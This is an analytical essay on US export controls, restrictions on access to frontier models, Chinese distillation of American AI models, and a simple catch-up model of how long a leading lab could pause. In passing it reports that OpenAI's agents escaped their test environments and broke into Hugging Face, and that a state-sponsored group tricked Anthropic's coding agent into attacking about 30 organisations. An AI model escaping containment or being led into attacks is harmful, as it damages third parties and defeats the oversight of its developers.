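The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. Sites that operate as one system count together. Data centres already above the limit have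 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

Clusters just below the limit are still useful. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission's examples assume that chips run at half their peak speed. At that rate, 750 H100s would take the following times.

| Task | FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 35 minutes |
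| Training DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Reaching the EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 10 months |
| Reaching the California threshold | 10²⁶ | 8½ years |

The rule will therefore do little to stop a company from fine-tuning a small student model, but it is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model abroad. A company might rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. That would be awkward for one large training run, which needs fast links between chips, but would work better for generating synthetic data or serving customers.

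American policy has loosened in at least one respect. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes a January rule under which officials review sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse. Sellers must meet strict conditions, including checks on customers and remote access. If the government grants many of these licences, Chinese companies could use the chips at home to make up for some of what they lose abroad.

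### What Moonshot and DeepSeek expect to lose

The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Cornelißen estimates that Kimi K4 would then come out in mid-2027 at the earliest.

Even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, waiting twelve months between releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, because the lag grows every day until the next release. Intermediate versions such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce the effect. Moonshot may also keep some of its foreign computing power, since the rule exempts smaller amounts and allows companies to apply for licences.

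DeepSeek's researchers have made a similar estimate for distillation. The News International reports that in October they expected their lag to grow to nine months, from between three and six, if they lost access to distillation completely. This suggests that losing distillation could delay a company about as much as losing foreign chips, although the estimates come from different companies and assume different kinds of loss. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.5 is already late, faces both problems at once.

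Running a copied model also takes chips. One copy of Kimi K3 takes at least 35 H100s, so 750 H100s could hold at most 21 copies. If K3 uses 60 billion parameters for each token and the chips reach a tenth of their top speed when generating text, they could produce about 50 billion tokens a day. That would serve roughly 50,000 programmers whose AI agents each write a million tokens a day. A company with millions of such customers would need far more chips, as would a developer that wanted thousands of copies to speed up its own research. The 750 chips would be enough for an intelligence agency that wanted a few copies for hacking.

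### Restricting the models themselves

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to the models directly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Commerce Department directive that required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The government's apparent reason was the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

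Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off its latest Fable and Mythos models for everyone. It restored some access on 1 July, reopening Fable to the public 19 days after the government imposed the restriction.

Controls like this can prevent harm that chip controls and compute thresholds can't. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers needed access to Claude, but they didn't have to train a model or buy advanced chips.

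A licence requirement for foreigners is much weaker against distillation, because distillers hide behind resellers and false identities. The June withdrawal stopped them only because it cut off access for everyone. It was also short, and they could try again once Fable reopened. Anthropic's October measures, which target attempts to extract reasoning, harm ordinary customers less and can stay in place.

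The withdrawal left allied governments and businesses with no contractual remedy. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain that software need it too. An allied hospital or power company that can't use it loses some of the time it has to fix flaws before open-weight models catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski are measured about the immediate harm, noting that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, which organisations can fix without frontier AI.

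The withdrawal also gave allied countries a reason to turn to open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released two weeks after Fable reopened. Licences for named allied organisations would weaken that reason. According to a law firm's update cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners. But a list of approved organisations takes time to draw up and leaves out most businesses.

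The November chip rule also burdens friendly countries. According to Morrison Foerster, companies now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, but many transactions for American-owned companies are exempt. A Singaporean data centre may have to wait for a licence that an American-owned competitor in the same city doesn't need. The Business Times reported that by late November Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

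## What copying does to the race between leaders and followers

Governments use chip controls, and companies use defences against distillation, to keep followers further behind. A longer lead lets a company charge more while nobody else sells a comparable model, and lets it slow down for safety without losing its place. Copying shortens the lead, which threatens both advantages and gives the leader a reason to keep its best models to itself.

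### Whether a leader can earn back its costs

Suppose a leader spends $5 billion developing a model, then earns $1 billion a month from it, after paying for the chips that run it, until a follower matches the model and this margin disappears. With a seven-month lag, the leader earns $7 billion and makes a $2 billion profit. With a three-month lag, it earns $3 billion and loses $2 billion. A leader that expected the shorter lag would not develop the model, so the follower would have nothing to copy.

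These numbers are only an example, and their least realistic assumption is that the leader suddenly loses its whole margin. Many customers stay with a supplier they have built software around, and some government departments won't buy a Chinese model. If the model sells for a year and followers catch up after three months, the leader needs another $2 billion from the remaining nine months to recover its costs, so it has to keep about 22% of its original margin. A growing market also helps, because at $2 billion a month the leader would recover its costs in two and a half months.

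A leader also faces American rivals. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Even a complete end to Chinese distillation would therefore be unlikely to give a leader seven months without a serious rival.

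So far, copying has not made frontier development unprofitable. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote that AI companies were not yet making a profit, mainly because of research costs. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an article critical of Anthropic, reports that by September the company had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, five months after its accusation against Alibaba became known, so buyers could consider the risk of copying.

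Investment has kept growing too. Ho described the American data-centre boom as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks, and said single sites would soon cost tens of billions of dollars. Investment might have grown faster without copying, and much of it is a bet on future models more than current ones. But the evidence fits Ben Thompson's view, published in Stratechery in July, that the frontier companies would be fine despite Chinese competition.

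### Models that stay private

A follower needs to query a model to distil it. Ho points out that leaders could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers, which would make it hard for followers to keep up by distillation.

How much a delayed release hurts the leader depends on how followers catch up. If they need the model's answers, they can't start until the leader releases it, so a leader that waits four months still gets its full period without competition, only later. If followers are working out the methods themselves, they use those four months to catch up, and a leader that was seven months ahead has only three months left to sell without competition.

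Anthropic has recently paused model launches, according to Lotz, though the company described this as a safety measure. Distillers lose access whatever the reason for the pause. Kevin Xu wrote in Interconnected that delaying or restricting releases of models such as Mythos and Fable would not really change the competition. He expects the loss of distillation to be only a temporary setback.

The public loses access as well. Independent researchers can't test a private model, and governments and businesses can't see what will soon be possible. The usual measurements of the lag also become less reliable, because they compare models that are for sale.

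Private models can also do harm. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Withholding a model from customers would not have prevented incidents that began during testing.

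Amodei's answer is to let outsiders inspect models before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In November he proposed a law requiring this of every frontier company. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. This would preserve some scrutiny of private models without giving distillers access. But a few evaluators can't try as many things as millions of customers, and they can inspect only what the company's systems make visible.

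### How long a leader can stop

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories, they observe that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. How long a leader can do so before being overtaken is limited by how far its followers lag behind.

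*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) models how quickly countries adopt the best available technology, which gives a rough idea of the time available. According to a summary in *Innovation, Technology Diffusion and Poverty Traps*, the model assumes that a country can catch up faster the further behind it is, because it has more to learn, and that an educated workforce speeds this up.

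A simplified version for AI measures ability in points on Epoch AI's general index. The leader gains g points a year. The follower gains f points a year by its own efforts, plus k times the gap G by learning from the leader:

follower's progress = f + kG

Here k covers every way of learning from the leader, including distillation, published methods and hiring. If the gap is small, the follower learns little and drops back. If the gap is large, the follower learns a lot and catches up. The gap therefore settles where both advance at the same speed:

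G = (g − f)/k

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so g is 14 and a three-month lag is 3.5 points. Nobody has measured f. If it is 8, the follower gains 8 points a year on its own and the other 6 from the leader, so k is 6/3.5, or about 1.7. If better defences then halved k, the gap would grow to 7 points, or six months.

If the leader stopped completely, the follower would draw level after

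(1/k) ln(1 + kG/f) years.

With these numbers, the leader could stop for about 3.9 months, which is longer than the three-month lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If the defences had already halved k and the gap had grown to six months, the leader could stop for 7.8 months.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The next table shows how much the results depend on the guess about f. In every row, k is set so that the lag starts at three months, and halving k doubles the lag to six months.

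| Follower's own progress (f), points a year | k | Time to draw level if the leader stops | Same, after k is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.8 months | 13.6 months |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.8 months | 9.6 months |
| 8 | 1.7 | 3.9 months | 7.8 months |
| 12 | 0.6 | 3.2 months | 6.5 months |

A leader with a three-month lead can stop for about twice as long when the follower learns nearly everything from it as when the follower is largely independent. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people who want to slow AI down should ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown and American-derived ones, which is close to the division between f and kG. But they count smuggled chips as American-derived, while in the model those chips belong in f because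 they keep working when the leader stops.

Chip controls work mainly by reducing f. If f fell from 8 to 5 while k stayed at 1.7, the lag would grow from three months to only four and a half, but the leader could stop for 7.2 months, nearly as long as if k had halved. A policy can therefore lengthen the pause available to a leader much more than its effect on the lag suggests.

A leader also keeps its lead longer by slowing down than by stopping. If the leader went at half speed, 7 points a year, a follower with an f of 8 would take 13.6 months to catch up. If the leader slowed only to 8 points a year, its lead would shrink but never quite disappear.

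The model leaves out a lot. It has only one leader and one follower, but a company that stopped alone would also have to worry about its American rivals. It treats f and k as constant, although a follower might work harder if it saw a chance to take the lead. It also uses the lag between published models, which may differ from the real lead. With f at 8, the leader can stop for about 1.3 times the lag, so a leader that was in fact nine months ahead could stop for almost a year.

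### What Anthropic has asked for

In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the average American lead over China at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He said it could have been 12 to 18 months without Chinese distillation. Anthropic called for tighter export controls.

If Chhabra is right, distillation has halved the lead. In the model above, distillation would then account for half of what followers learn from leaders. Chhabra is an executive whose company wants action against distillation, and gave no calculation in the remarks Seth reports. But DeepSeek's researchers, whose interests are different, reportedly expected a broadly similar effect from losing distillation, so the claim isn't implausible.

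In September, Amodei connected the lead to safety. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits with their governments' support, and thought they could do this without giving up the American lead. He also wanted the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

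In November, Amodei (2026) was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Instead he proposed a law under which the government could block dangerous training or releases. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

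Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run "very substantial" for a company only a few months ahead of its American rivals. Amodei also said, in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it will postpone them by only two to three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models while pretraining is on hold. In the simple model above, a complete six-week stop would reduce a 3.5-point lead to about 2 points, but Anthropic has not stopped completely.

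Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also covers only part of the benefit, since better weight security would be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Outsiders can't check this, but embedded evaluators could.

The AI Futures Project expects waiting periods to have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimates are two and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence,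 meaning AI far beyond human ability. It estimates a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. The waits add up over several generations of models, but research continues during each one with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

A delay of about four months would fit within a lead of six to nine months. With a three-month lead, the same delay would let Chinese companies pull ahead unless they slowed down too. Neither lead is long enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

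Some critics think even that would be too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

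Such an agreement looks difficult, because a follower has little reason to accept a pause that would keep it behind the leader. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, rejected American calls to slow down and said that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times regard the American debate as an attempt to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Amodei's insistence on keeping both the lead and the export controls makes that suspicion easier to understand.

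Each side would also need proof that the other had stopped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards and building limits on large training runs into the hardware. Distillation would let developers get more ability out of runs below the limit. But if the leaders had stopped, their followers would have no better models to distill, so distillation would mostly spread abilities that already existed.

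### Whether leaders would use a longer lead for safety

The discussion of pauses so far assumes that a leader with more time would spend some of it on safety, but the leader could also use the time to get further ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's effort to stay in front pushes others to race too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead helps Anthropic spread good safety practices but also accelerates the field.

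Past leads are weak evidence for the sceptics' view. On the index that the Washington think tank SCSP charted, the American lead was much larger in September 2023 than it has been since, and the companies did not use it to pause. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so a pause then would have achieved little. If he is right, no one has yet seen what a leader does with a long lead when a pause would be useful.

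Recent events could support the opposite view. Anthropic announced its delay a few weeks after reporting that it had sharply reduced distillation. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that American companies have become more willing to slow down because Chinese ones are starting to fall behind. The timing fits, but Amodei gave other reasons for the delay, and Anthropic's worries about security and alignment could explain it equally well.

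Politicians may not let companies use a longer lead to pause. Qi cites a Reuters report that in September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China. The United States was ahead by most measures at the time. If officials treat any lead as too small to risk, a longer lead won't produce a pause.

In an article for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack argues that a lead of a few months in research is almost illusory if China can distil American models or steal their weights. In Parrack's view, the more lasting American advantage is in computing power, which the article puts at nine to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the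 results of earlier ones. The American company could therefore match the Chinese one's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

On this argument, copying does less to prevent a slowdown than the lag suggests, because a country that copied the best American model would still have far fewer chips to run it on. Careful development may also cause less delay than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

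The argument depends on export controls holding and American companies being able to coordinate. It applies more to deploying AI in the economy and the armed forces than to misuse, which takes few chips.

### Followers that slow down with the leader

Copying also makes followers depend on leaders. If a Chinese company gets much of its progress from American models, it will slow down when those models stop improving. Amodei's critics in Washington assume that China would continue at the same pace, which would be true only if its companies relied little on American ones. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the main reason for China's progress.

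In the simple model, Xu's proposal to leave some distillation alone could therefore give the leader more time to stop, a benefit he did not intend.

Suppose better defences halve k, but Chinese companies respond as Xu predicts, by building up their own supply of training data, and f rises from 8 to 11. The lag would grow at first, then return to three months. The leader could then pause for only 3.4 months, compared with 3.9 before the new defences. If f stayed at 8, the same defences would double the possible pause to 7.8 months. Chinese companies would need time to build up their data, so a leader that wanted stronger defences to make room for a pause would do better to pause soon after introducing them.
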